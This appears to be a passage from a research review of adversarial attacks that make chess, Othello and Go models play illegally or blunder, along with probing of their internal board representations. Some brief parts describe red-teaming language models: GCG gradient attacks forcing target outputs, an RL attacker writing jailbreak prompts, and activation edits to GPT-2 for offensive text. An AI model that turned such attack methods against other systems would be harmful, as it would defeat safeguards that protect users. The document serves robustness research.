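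GCG has more than 30 successors. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have designed variants that outperform these successors at forcing a model to output random sequences of tokens, which is probably the language-model task closest to forcing a chosen illegal move. GCG's record may therefore understate what gradient attacks can do. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compares gradient attacks with reinforcement learning, search and human attackers, still describes gradient attacks as unreliable.

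### Adding stones to Go positions

Go offers the best evidence on attacks that edit a game. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a game that would make strong Go programs play badly. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and try to surround territory. Programs such as KataGo use a network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a tree search to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the blunders an attack causes because these programs choose only from legal moves and so cannot be made to break the rules.

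Lan and colleagues stopped a game at some point and added one or two stones to the end of the history, leaving the earlier moves unchanged and legal. The stones had to be "meaningless", defined as changing the chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points compared with a pass. The researchers used a strong version of KataGo to estimate these chances. An attack on the program's choice of move succeeded if the program played well in the original position but, after the addition, chose a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

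Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many for the slow examiner to evaluate, so Lan and colleagues used the target's faster network to exclude most of them. Suppose an attack must make the network's estimate of the chance of winning wrong by at least 0.5, while changing the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1. The network's estimate for the altered position must then differ from the examiner's estimate for the original by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Checking each candidate takes one run of the network, and this test eliminated more than 99% of them.

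When KataGo played without tree search, adding one stone to a position made it blunder at least once in 70% of games, and adding up to two did so in 92%. Search helped only when KataGo used a fair amount of it. In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, up to two added stones caused a blunder in every game when KataGo examined 25 continuations per move, and in 13 games when it examined 50. These rates are high partly because a game counted if KataGo blundered in any one of its altered positions.

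Amateur players could see that all the sampled blunders by networks without search turned a win into a loss. Lan and colleagues traced many of the errors to the networks' reliance on the most recent move. Averaging the network's output over two histories that ended with different moves reduced the attack's success rate on the 19 games from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. A sequence model receives only the moves in order, so it could well have a similar weakness.

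Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that these histories are unrealistic because they imply that KataGo chose a pointless move on its previous turn. They add that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. The objection is fair if the question is whether KataGo can lose real games in this way, but it has less force for a test of soundness. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. Reinforcement learning can provide a way to do this.

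### Training an attacker against a frozen model

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The attacked model, called the victim, has frozen weights. For chess, the attacker would play White and choose each legal move a in position s with probability π(a|s). It would receive a reward of 1 if the victim made an illegal reply and 0 if the game ended without one. The average reward would then equal the attack success rate, so the attacker would be trained directly to increase that rate.

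A simple version of the training rule adjusts the attacker's weights θ after each game by

Δθ ∝ (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where R is the game's reward, b is the average reward in comparable games, and the sum runs over the attacker's moves. Games that went better than average make all their moves more likely, and games that went worse make them less likely. Suppose the attacker plays 16 games from the same opening and four succeed. The average is 0.25, so moves in the successful games receive a weight of 0.75 and moves in the others −0.25.

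*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses a similar method on language models. For each harmful request, the attacker writes 16 prompts, the victim answers them, and a classifier determines which succeeded. In chess, *Mixture of Masters* (2026) uses legality as a reward for the opposite purpose, to train a model to play legal moves.

The advantage over one-step search is that a move can earn credit for an error that happens much later. Because a greedy victim's replies are fixed, each history s has a definite value V(s) on White's turn. It is 1 if White can force an illegal reply at some point and 0 otherwise:

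V(s) = max over a ∈ W(s) of:

- 1, if the victim's reply m(sa) is illegal;
- 0, if the game is over after a;
- V(s a m(sa)), if the reply is legal and the game continues.

Suppose the victim answers e2e4 with f7f6 and then answers d1h5 with the illegal b8c6. The position before d1h5 has a value of 1, so e2e4 also has a value of 1. Nobody could calculate V for all of chess, but an attacker can learn to approximate it from games.

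A reinforcement-learning attacker must sometimes succeed in order to learn. Random moves cause even the next-token Lichess-16M model to make an illegal move in about one game in ten, so an untrained attacker would receive rewards from the start. Balogh and Jelasity measured 0.9 seconds per game for random moves against Random-10M. At that speed, 100,000 practice games would take about 25 hours on one chip, not counting the attacker's own computation. Against a much sounder model, almost every game would end with no reward. A tester could then give partial credit for raising the probability of an illegal reply, but the attacker might learn to collect partial credit without ever causing an error.

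### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues provide the most thorough demonstration of this approach, training attackers called adversarial policies to beat KataGo at Go. The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its tree search examines many continuations before each move, and its network learns to predict the move the search preferred and the winner of the game. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker the same way, except that it played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns. They also changed the attacker's search so that it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Ordinary tree search predicts the opponent's moves with the player's own network, which would be wrong here because the two players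 are so different.

This imitation of the victim is imperfect when KataGo also uses tree search. Wang and colleagues tried simulating the victim's search in full, which took computation proportional to the amount of search. Against a KataGo that examined only eight positions per move, one attacker won 88% of games with the full simulation and 15% without it. A chess model with greedy decoding does no search, so an attacker could predict its replies perfectly by running the network.

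An untrained attacker loses almost every game to KataGo, which makes learning difficult. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones when it won often enough. Later they also increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Lan and colleagues object that KataGo would have won under the scoring that people normally use. When Wang and colleagues prohibited such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

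They then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the group. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. KataGo is much stronger than any human player when it examines 4,096 positions per move, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the standard version at that setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the attacker took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker exploited a particular weakness in KataGo and still lost to human amateurs.

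These games support the argument for planning ahead. For most of a lost game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. An attacker that relied on this estimate and looked only one reply ahead would have had no reason to begin the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game by a later version of the attacker in which the outline of the group is visible around move 65 and KataGo completes a loose encirclement around move 98. The attacker's trained network seems to do much of this planning, because searching more than 600 positions per move did not improve the attacker's results.

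Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The weakness has also been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that none of three defences withstood newly trained attackers.

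A chess attacker would probably start with simple exploits too. If any violation earned a reward, it might learn to prolong the game past move 150, where many of the GPT-2 models break down, or to provoke false endings. To find errors in how the pieces move, a tester would have to block these exploits by stopping games at around move 140 and forbidding the end marker, much as Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick.

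The KataGo results don't imply that attacks on chess sequence models need planning, since one-step search makes most of these models fail in nearly every game. Planning would matter most against models like the next-token Lichess-16M, which often withstands the search attacks in games from familiar openings.

### Attackers that read the victim's activations

Wang and colleagues' attackers saw only the outputs of KataGo's network. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested whether an attacker learns faster if it can also see the victim's internal state. They used a simulated football game in which each network controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims and then four types of attacker against each:

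- a black-box attacker that saw only the pitch;
- one that also saw the probabilities of the victim's next actions and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing;
- one that saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network;
- one that saw all of these.

All three types of attacker with extra information scored more net points per game than the black-box attacker. The two that could see the activations did best. After five million time steps of training, they played as well as the black-box attacker did after 50 million.

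Part of this advantage may not carry over to chess. In football both sides act simultaneously, so predicting the victim's next action is valuable. Chess players take turns, and an attacker who can run a greedy model can get its exact reply to any move without reading its activations. The activations could still help the attacker judge whether the model is close to losing track of the position, which might lead to errors several moves later.

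The Board State Oracle also reads activations, but it follows a fixed formula, whereas a trained attacker would learn which activations precede illegal replies. The Oracle's poor results therefore do not necessarily count against this idea.

Casper and colleagues also let an attacker change the activations of the language model GPT-2 to make it produce offensive text. As with Othello, these changes would not by themselves refute soundness.

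### Comparing the families

The table gives the best rate reported for each kind of attack. The last two rows use reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Access needed | Planning depth | Cost | What was measured | Best reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on chess models, Balogh and Jelasity | Output probabilities | One move and one reply | About 29 seconds per game against Random-10M | Games with an illegal move or false ending | 100% against several models |
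| GCG on language models, Zou and colleagues | Weights | None; changes one token per round | One backward pass and many forward passes per round | Exact target phrases | 88% |
| Added stones in Go, Lan and colleagues | Network outputs and a strong examiner | None; adds one or two stones | Often tens of thousands of network runs per game | Games with at least one blunder | 100% of 19 games with light search, 68% with more |
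| Adversarial policy in Go, Wang and colleagues | Network outputs | Whole game | About 2,200 days of training on one data-centre chip | Games won | 100% without search, 97.3% at a superhuman setting |
| White-box policy in football, Casper and colleagues | Outputs and activations | Whole match | 5 million training steps to match 50 million without the extra access | Net points per game | No success rate |

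The rates cannot be compared across rows. Only the first row concerns illegal moves. Both Go studies attacked KataGo, but Lan and colleagues needed a blunder in just one of many altered positions, while Wang and colleagues had to win a complete game with their own moves. The effort required is not comparable either, because a trained attacker can play any number of further games without more training, whereas the search on chess models starts over each time.

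Comparisons within a row are more reliable. Balogh and Jelasity ran their five adversaries against the same models, Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same task, and Casper and colleagues changed only what the attacker could see. The released chess models would allow a similar test across the attack families, with the same openings, a limit of 140 moves and equal computing time, including time spent training the attacker.

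## Tests with altered games and unfamiliar positions

In an attack, researchers search for the inputs that a model handles worst. They have also changed games in simpler ways, without choosing each change for its effect on the model's errors, and measured how often the model still plays legally. This gives an error rate for one kind of unfamiliar input. An illegal reply to a valid history still disproves soundness, but a high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate under attack, because the researchers did not search for hard cases.

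### Detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues let an Othello model play both sides of a game. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move, and the model had to continue from there. In a random detour, they chose the replacement at random. In an adversarial detour, they used the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The Adversarial Detours attack on chess models uses the lowest-probability legal move on every turn.

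They tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The table shows the share of games without an illegal move.

| Training games and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games, random detours | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Random games, adversarial detours | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |
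| Championship games, random detours | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship games, adversarial detours | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The columns show the chance of a detour at each move. At 1%, about 55% of 60-move games have no detour. If the championship model played all of those legally, as it did in the 0% column, it played only a quarter to a third of the remaining games legally.

The perfect score in the 0% column is probably misleading. A model that always plays its top choice produces the same game every time unless something, such as a warm-up sequence, varies the opening. On held-out games, the championship model's first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of them, which is close to the model's score with 10% detours. The detours may have moved the model off the one line it played perfectly without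 making it much worse.

The model trained on random games did far better, but it still made illegal moves. The standard errors imply about 100 games per setting, so roughly 18 of its 800 games with detours contained one. At its held-out error rate of 0.01%, about five would be expected.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that models trained on random data recover more of the true structure than models trained on real games. The Othello comparison alone can't establish this, because the random dataset was nearly 180 times as large. Their models of taxi routes give better evidence. One was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic. With 1% random detours, the first validly completed 69% of its journeys and the second only 52%, despite its larger dataset. A model trained on 91 million random walks completed 99%.

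Chess results from training sets of equal size suggest that the type of game has a smaller effect. Against random moves, Balogh and Jelasity's next-token models broke the rules about once in 40 replies, whether trained on 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality games. The two tests were not identical, because each model started from openings of the kind it had trained on. I would still be cautious about attributing the whole gap in Othello to the type of game.

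### Two histories that reach the same board

In chess, the move sequences g1f3 g8f6 b1c3 and b1c3 g8f6 g1f3 lead to the same position, so the same continuations are legal after both. A model that works from the position should treat the two histories alike, but one that relies on patterns in the move list may not.

To test this in Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked pairs of different move histories that led to the same board.

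1. After the first history, they sampled 30 continuations to the end of the game, using only moves to which the model gave a probability above 0.01.
2. They fed the same continuations to the model after the second history.
3. If any move in any continuation now had a probability of 0.01 or less, the model failed on that pair.

The model trained on random games passed 98% of the time, while the championship model passed 0% of the time to two decimal places, the same as an untrained network.

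The 0% does not show how inconsistent the championship model is. Random games diverge quickly, so the shared boards must nearly all come from early in the game. Each continuation would be about 50 moves long, which makes about 1,500 comparisons per pair. If these were independent, a model with a 99.9% chance of being consistent on each comparison would pass only 22% of the time.

A model that predicts good moves is also more likely to fail because of the threshold. A model trained on random games might give each of ten legal moves a probability of about 0.1, so small differences between the two histories don't affect the result. A championship model might give a legal but unpopular move 0.012 after one history and 0.009 after the other, and fail because these fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Since soundness concerns only the move the model plays, a sound model could fail every pair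 in this way.

A model can also pass this test without knowing the game. If it always gave each of the 60 squares a probability of 1/60, or about 0.017, every move would exceed the threshold regardless of the preceding moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pairs of different boards, looking for continuations that are legal from the first board but not from the second. The model trained on random games detected nearly all of these differences, and the championship model detected 27%. 65% of the differences implied by the championship model's probabilities were real.

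Testing only one move ahead would have missed much of the problem. For the taxi model trained on random walks, Vafa and colleagues compared histories that ended at the same place. All of them passed when the comparison covered only the next step, but only half passed when it covered full continuations.

### A model that reads the board

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* appears to contradict the attack results. It reports that a transformer with 270 million parameters plays legal moves almost every time, even in positions very different from its training data.

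The training method comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The network learned from about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with the move Stockfish preferred. Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only after a pawn promotes.

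The model chooses among 1,968 possible moves, and the researchers did not mask the illegal ones, so the model has to avoid them itself. However, its input is a FEN string rather than the game history. A FEN string is a standard line of text that lists the piece on every square, the side to move, castling rights, any possible en passant capture and two move counters.

| Test | Legal moves |
|---|---|
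| Ordinary positions and puzzles, 1,000 of each | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% |
| Full games of standard chess | 99.92% |
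| Full games of Chess960 | 99.36% |
| Full games of Horde | 95.96% |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model played legally 94.74% of the time as White and 97.18% as Black.

These are impressive results for positions absent from training, but the Chess960 figure overstates how well the model handles the shuffled pieces. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, and advancing any pawn one or two squares is always legal, so a model that always played d2d4 would score 100%. Across the 959 starting positions, the 270-million-parameter model made 851 pawn advances, 74 legal knight moves and 34 illegal moves. Excluding pawn advances, 34 of its 108 moves (31%) were illegal. A plausible cause is that it sometimes plays a familiar developing move such as g1f3 when the piece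 on g1 is no longer a knight, but the published counts do not show which illegal moves it made.

The weakness was narrower on the puzzles, where all four illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king from attack. In one case, the model moved the black queen to g2, which would have been checkmate if the move had not exposed Black's king. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the model usually handled them correctly.

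Pins cannot explain the errors on the boards full of rooks and knights, because Black has only a king, which can neither pin a piece nor give check. Some of these boards could never occur in a real game, since a side can have at most ten knights even with promotion. The model's moves were mostly legal even when they were poor. On these boards, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's preferred move.

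*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a 2026 version of the study, describes these results as showing "robust rule-based reasoning" but more limited strategy.

### Tracking the position and applying the rules

The legal moves after a history s depend only on the position it produces. If b(s) is that position, including castling and en passant rights, and R(b) is the set of moves the rules allow in position b, then

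W(s) = R(b(s)).

A model that reads a move list has to track the position, b(s), and then apply the rules by choosing a move from R(b(s)). A model that reads a FEN string is given b(s) and only has to apply the rules. The equation divides the task into these two parts, but a trained network may not handle them in separate stages.

In principle, this resolves the contradiction, because only the attacked models had to track the position, and Walker and Lyons showed that unfamiliar play makes tracking much less accurate.

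Some tracking errors are harmless. For example, a model that misplaces a bishop may still play a legal pawn move. Walker and Lyons describe an earlier evaluation of language models that accounts for this by comparing the legal moves in the predicted position with those in the true one.

But tracking may not be the main reason the two sets of results look so different. The board-reading model played legally in 97.2% of positions with extra pieces. By coincidence, the Illegal Move Oracle succeeded in 97.2% of games against Balogh and Jelasity's next-token Random-10M model. The first figure is per move and the second is per game, so comparing them requires converting one to the other's unit.

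The table does this only for illegal moves. It leaves out false endings, which the board-reading model cannot produce. It also leaves out the failures missing from Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, most of which probably happened after move 150. Allie, the model of human play from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, has 355 million parameters, was trained on 91 million games, and reads the move history.

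| Model | Input | Situation | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter model | Position | Chess960 games | 0.6% |
| 270-million-parameter model | Position | Extra pieces | 2.8% |
| Allie | Moves | Random games | 0.1% |
| Allie | Moves | Random games, in check | 3.4% |
| Random-10M | Moves | Opponent plays random moves | 0.2% |
| Random-10M | Moves | Illegal Move Oracle | 1.7% |

Against an opponent playing random moves, Random-10M makes an illegal move in about 0.2% of its replies, or 1% if all the missing failures were illegal moves. Even under the strongest attack, its error rate is lower than the board-reading model's in positions with extra pieces. The situations differ too much to show which model is better at chess rules, partly because Random-10M trained on random games, where extra queens and knights are common. But the supposedly robust model and the supposedly unsound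 one have error rates of the same order of magnitude.

Per-move error rates can also be converted to per-game rates. If the board-reading model plays 40 moves per game and its errors are independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games, even with nobody trying to make it fail.

Separating position tracking from rule application resolves only part of the conflict. Differences in the unit of measurement and the use of an adversary explain most of the rest. Allie's results support this, because it has to track the position and still makes very few illegal moves in random games. Without an adversary, a model given the moves can appear as robust as one given the board.

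Tracking errors are also unlikely to explain every successful attack. The board-reading model is given the correct position and still makes illegal moves, so some errors come from applying the rules.

A direct test would train two models on the same games, one reading moves and the other reading positions, and run the Illegal Move Oracle against both. The attack would need almost no changes for the second model, since the adversary would give it the position after each legal move under consideration instead of the longer move history. If the position-reading model made only legal moves in most games and the move-reading model did not, tracking the board would be the main weakness. If both failed, better tracking alone would not produce a sound model. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* includes no adversary, but its trained model is available, so only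 one of the two models would need training.

A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but a single FEN string doesn't record earlier positions, so a model that reads only the current position can't detect repetitions. The board-reading model drew 41% of its fast games on Lichess, which the researchers attributed to this limitation. It affects the model's results but not the legality of its moves.

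### Removing the check sign

Chess players write a plus sign after a move that gives check, as in Nd4+. The sign is redundant because the moves already determine whether the king is under attack. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign to see how Karvonen's chess model, often called ChessGPT, would respond.

Kutasov and Steinberg took games in which Black had just given check and removed the plus sign that marks it, for example changing "Nd4+ 26." to "Nd4 26.", before asking the model for White's move. The share of legal replies fell from about 100% to 60%. Thirty internal features that normally signal a check almost never became active. Kutasov and Steinberg warn that the work, a five-day student project, may contain bugs. But a later team, whose work Yusuf describes in *Checking out models*, found nearly the same drop,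 from 99.3% to 57.6%.

ChessGPT may have learned only that certain moves tend to follow a plus sign, not what a check is. Yusuf takes this view, writing that without the symbol the model "genuinely does not know it is in check".

A second result from Kutasov and Steinberg is hard to reconcile with that. When they cut games off just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time, so it must get information about the attack on the king from the moves. Yusuf's team found something similar with checkmate, which the notation marks with #. They removed every check sign from 1,000 games that ended in checkmate and asked for the final symbol. The model gave # in 72.9% of the games and a plus sign in nearly all the rest. It could almost always detect the attack on the king, but it often failed to detect that the king had no escape.

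Both tests used only positions where a sign belonged, so a model that added a plus sign to every move would have done well on the first. But such a model would have predicted ordinary games poorly, because most of their moves don't give check.

I think reliance on a cue is the better explanation. Every check in the 16 million training games had its sign, so a move without one always meant there was no check. Deleting the sign from a checking move therefore gives the model false evidence that there is no check. The network seems able to work out a check when it has to write the sign, but uses that ability much less when it chooses a reply.

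Kutasov and Steinberg also thought that 60% was too high for a model that ignored checks altogether, since most moves in such positions would be illegal. But in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, the model that had never trained on replies to check put only 0.48 of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Although the positions were different and probability is not the same measure as the share of legal first choices, making legal moves around 60% of the time is not clearly better than what a model without the rule might achieve.

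Whether the altered text is evidence against soundness depends on the definition of a valid sequence. The moves are legal and a human reader could easily follow them, but in the notation of the training data, a checking move without its sign is a mistake. The experiment is therefore a poor counterexample to soundness, though it is good evidence of how the model recognises checks.

### Training without the sign

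Yusuf's team then removed the plus signs from 10,000 games and trained ChessGPT further on them.

| | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal replies to check, with the sign | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Legal replies to check, without the sign | 57.6% | 92.2% |
| Same move with and without the sign | 43.2% | 63.0% |

Yusuf concludes that the training forced the model to develop a new way of computing checks from the positions of the pieces. It may instead have taught the model to use a computation it already had. The second possibility fits the model's earlier success at predicting the sign and the use of less than 0.1% of the original number of games. A useful control would be to give the same 10,000 games to a model that had never trained on replies to check. If that model improved just as quickly, the fast recovery would be little evidence of what ChessGPT had already learned.

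The team's other experiments are harder to interpret. When they trained the model on games with plus signs added at random, its rate of legal moves in ordinary positions fell to about 50%. Yusuf thinks this confirms that the model depends heavily on the symbol. But the rate fell to about 50% whether or not the test games contained false signs, so the training must have damaged the model more generally. Adding a false sign to the original model's input, without further training, would be a cleaner test.

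Deleting the x that marks a capture lowered the original model's share of legal moves from 99.1% to 89.6%. After further training on 10,000 games without the x, only 49% of moves were legal when the x was present and 45% when it was absent. Yusuf suggests that the x may matter more to how the model processes moves, or that the training set-up was unsuitable for captures. It is not yet known which explanation is right, so the success with the plus sign is encouraging but may not carry over to other cues.

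The missing check sign cannot explain the failures of Balogh and Jelasity's models, because UCI notation has no check sign and the models had to work out every check from the moves throughout training. Allie had to do the same, and it answered most checks legally even in random games. A model can therefore learn to recognize checks without the sign, at least when nobody is choosing the positions to make it fail.

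## What measurements inside the models show

An illegal move alone rarely shows whether the model lost track of the position or misapplied the rules. Researchers therefore try to read the board from the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then alter those numbers and see whether the next move changes. In several such experiments, editing the board encoded in the activations changed the network's moves to fit the rules for the edited position. Balogh and Jelasity, however, conclude that the board they read from the activations plays no causal role in most of their chess models.

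### Reading 64 squares from a list of numbers

Most board-state probes are linear. For every square i and every possible content c (13 options in chess), the probe has a list of weights w that is as long as the activation vector a. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(square i contains c) = exp(w_{i,c} · a) / Σ exp(w_{i,c′} · a), summed over all 13 options c′.

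Researchers know the true position after every move of a recorded game, so they can adjust the probe's weights until its predictions match, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, which isn't enough to work out a chess position from a list of moves. If the probe predicts the position accurately, the network must have done most of the computation.

The best probe that Karvonen trained on ChessGPT identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in unseen games. A probe on an untrained network reached 74.7%, which shows that much of the board is easy to guess. Even at 99.6%, the probe misclassifies a square in about one position in four.

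A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the board squares are labelled. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each Othello square as black, white or empty, and the error rate never fell below 20%. A probe with an extra layer reduced it to 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a linear probe reads the same network with 99.6% accuracy if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The network predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so the actual colours matter little for its predictions.

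### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the position, but the network might not use that information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues picked one square of an Othello position and changed the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square was a different disc. They did this at the latest move in the history, from a middle layer through the last, and left the input unchanged. If the network uses this representation, the moves it predicts should be legal on the altered board.

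The score for each case is its number of errors. If the altered board has ten legal moves, an error is any illegal move among the network's ten most probable moves or any legal move missing from them. One illegal move in the ten therefore counts as two errors. The baseline in the table is the error count without an edit, when the network's predictions fit the original board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
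|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one disc changed | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, one disc changed | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, one disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most impressive case because no game in the training data could have led to them. Nanda and colleagues also used a much simpler edit. They took the direction v formed by the probe's weights for "mine" on a given square and added a multiple of it to the activations: a′ = a + αv.

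Karvonen edited a chess model's internal representation of the board. He found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the model's activations. The move list in the input still placed the pawn on c2. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited model, which often tried to move the missing piece.

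The edit did more than stop the model from moving that one pawn. Stopping those moves alone could also produce a good score on this test, since most other moves would be legal on both boards. But it would not produce moves that are legal only with the pawn gone, such as another piece moving onto the vacated square. At least 6.6% of the edited model's moves must have been of this kind, because only 85.4% were legal on the original board. The edit was still imprecise, and it made the probe's reading of other pawns less distinct.

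### Attacking the probe

The Board State Oracle tries to cause illegal moves by making the probe misread the board. Balogh and Jelasity confirm that the probe was much less accurate under this attack than in ordinary games. Yet the attack forced an illegal move from the next-token Random-10M model in only 13.4% of games, compared with 44.5% for the Illegal Move Oracle. They infer that the board state the probe decodes has only a weak causal link to the network's moves.

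The Board State Oracle's weak attack is poor evidence that a wrong internal board and illegal moves are unrelated. Random moves forced an illegal move in 9.3% of games, but those games lasted more than twice as long as games against the Oracle. Per reply, the model made an illegal move about 0.6% of the time against the Oracle and 0.17% against random moves. The model thus seems three or four times as likely to make an illegal move in positions that the probe misreads. This doesn't prove that a wrong board causes the errors, because an unusual position could confuse the probe and the network separately.

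The probe's errors are another problem. For this model, it identifies 95.5% of squares correctly in ordinary games, which leaves about three wrong squares per position. Its accuracy is only 88.1% on squares that hold a piece or where it predicts one. But the model's first choice of move is legal 99.86% of the time in such games. A network that relied on a board with three errors could hardly do so well, so if this one relies on an internal board at all, the probe decodes it poorly. The adversary may therefore have exploited faults that exist only in the probe.

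The labels may be part of the problem, because Balogh and Jelasity gave each piece the same label whichever side was to move. They acknowledge that such labels are harder for a probe to learn, though they consider their accuracies comparable to Karvonen's. For Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that a linear probe on the last layer scores 99.5% when pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours", but only 74.9% when they are labeled black and white.

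### Training the network and the probe together

Joint training adds the probe's loss to the loss for predicting moves, so it also adjusts the network to make the board state easier for the probe to read. For the Random-10M, Stockfish-8M and Lichess-16M models, the joint probes read between 99.99% and 100.00% of squares correctly in unseen games. If illegal moves came mainly from a poor representation of the board, these models should have been much harder to attack.

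Joint training did not make most of the models harder to attack. The Illegal Move Oracle succeeded against the next-token Random-10M model in 97.2% of games without joint training and 97.6% with it. Balogh and Jelasity call the effect on soundness negligible, which is accurate for the models trained on random games. But when games began with 60 random moves, which put the Lichess model in an unfamiliar position, every attack succeeded less often against its jointly trained version.

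| Adversary | Next-token objective | With joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| Random moves | 49.5% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial Detours | 37.4% | 29.4% |
| Model's preferred moves | 35.1% | 21.7% |
| Board State Oracle | 24.5% | 15.4% |

The gap for random moves is about seven standard errors, but it comes from one trained model of each kind, so different starting weights could explain some of it. A model that fails in 79.7% of games is not sound, no matter how accurately a probe can read the board from its activations.

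Near-perfect probes may have helped so little because joint training rewards the network for making the board readable in the last layer, but nothing in the loss requires it to choose moves from that copy. The network may have kept its old method of choosing moves and added a separate record of the board for the probe. In that case, the experiment shows that a network can contain a readable board without using it to choose moves, but leaves open whether the network also has a board that it does use.

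### Illegal moves on the probe's board

Balogh and Jelasity also checked the illegal moves that the Board State Oracle provoked against the board that the probe decoded. Suppose the white queen gives check from h5 and Black replies with the illegal b8c6. If the probe's board has no queen on h5, the reply is legal on that board, and a misread position could explain the error. If the probe's board shows the queen there, the reply is illegal on that board too, and the error needs another explanation.

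According to the caption of their results table, the figures give the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board, but according to the text, they give the share that are also illegal there.

| Training data | Next-token objective | With joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| Random-2M | 27.9% | 10.7% |
| Random-10M | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Millionbase-500k | 30.5% | 25.8% |
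| Stockfish-8M | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| Lichess-16M | 19.3% | 2.3% |

The caption is almost certainly right. The joint probes for the large datasets are nearly perfect in ordinary games, so a move that is illegal on the true board should usually be illegal on the board they decode. If the text were right, 97.7% of the jointly trained Lichess model's illegal moves would be legal on the board its probe decodes. That would also contradict Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the probe agrees with the true rules more than the model's moves do.

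The table is their best evidence when read this way. For about 98% of these illegal moves in the jointly trained Lichess model, the last layer contained a board on which the move was illegal. The network therefore had the information needed to avoid the error but did not use it, or did not use it in time.

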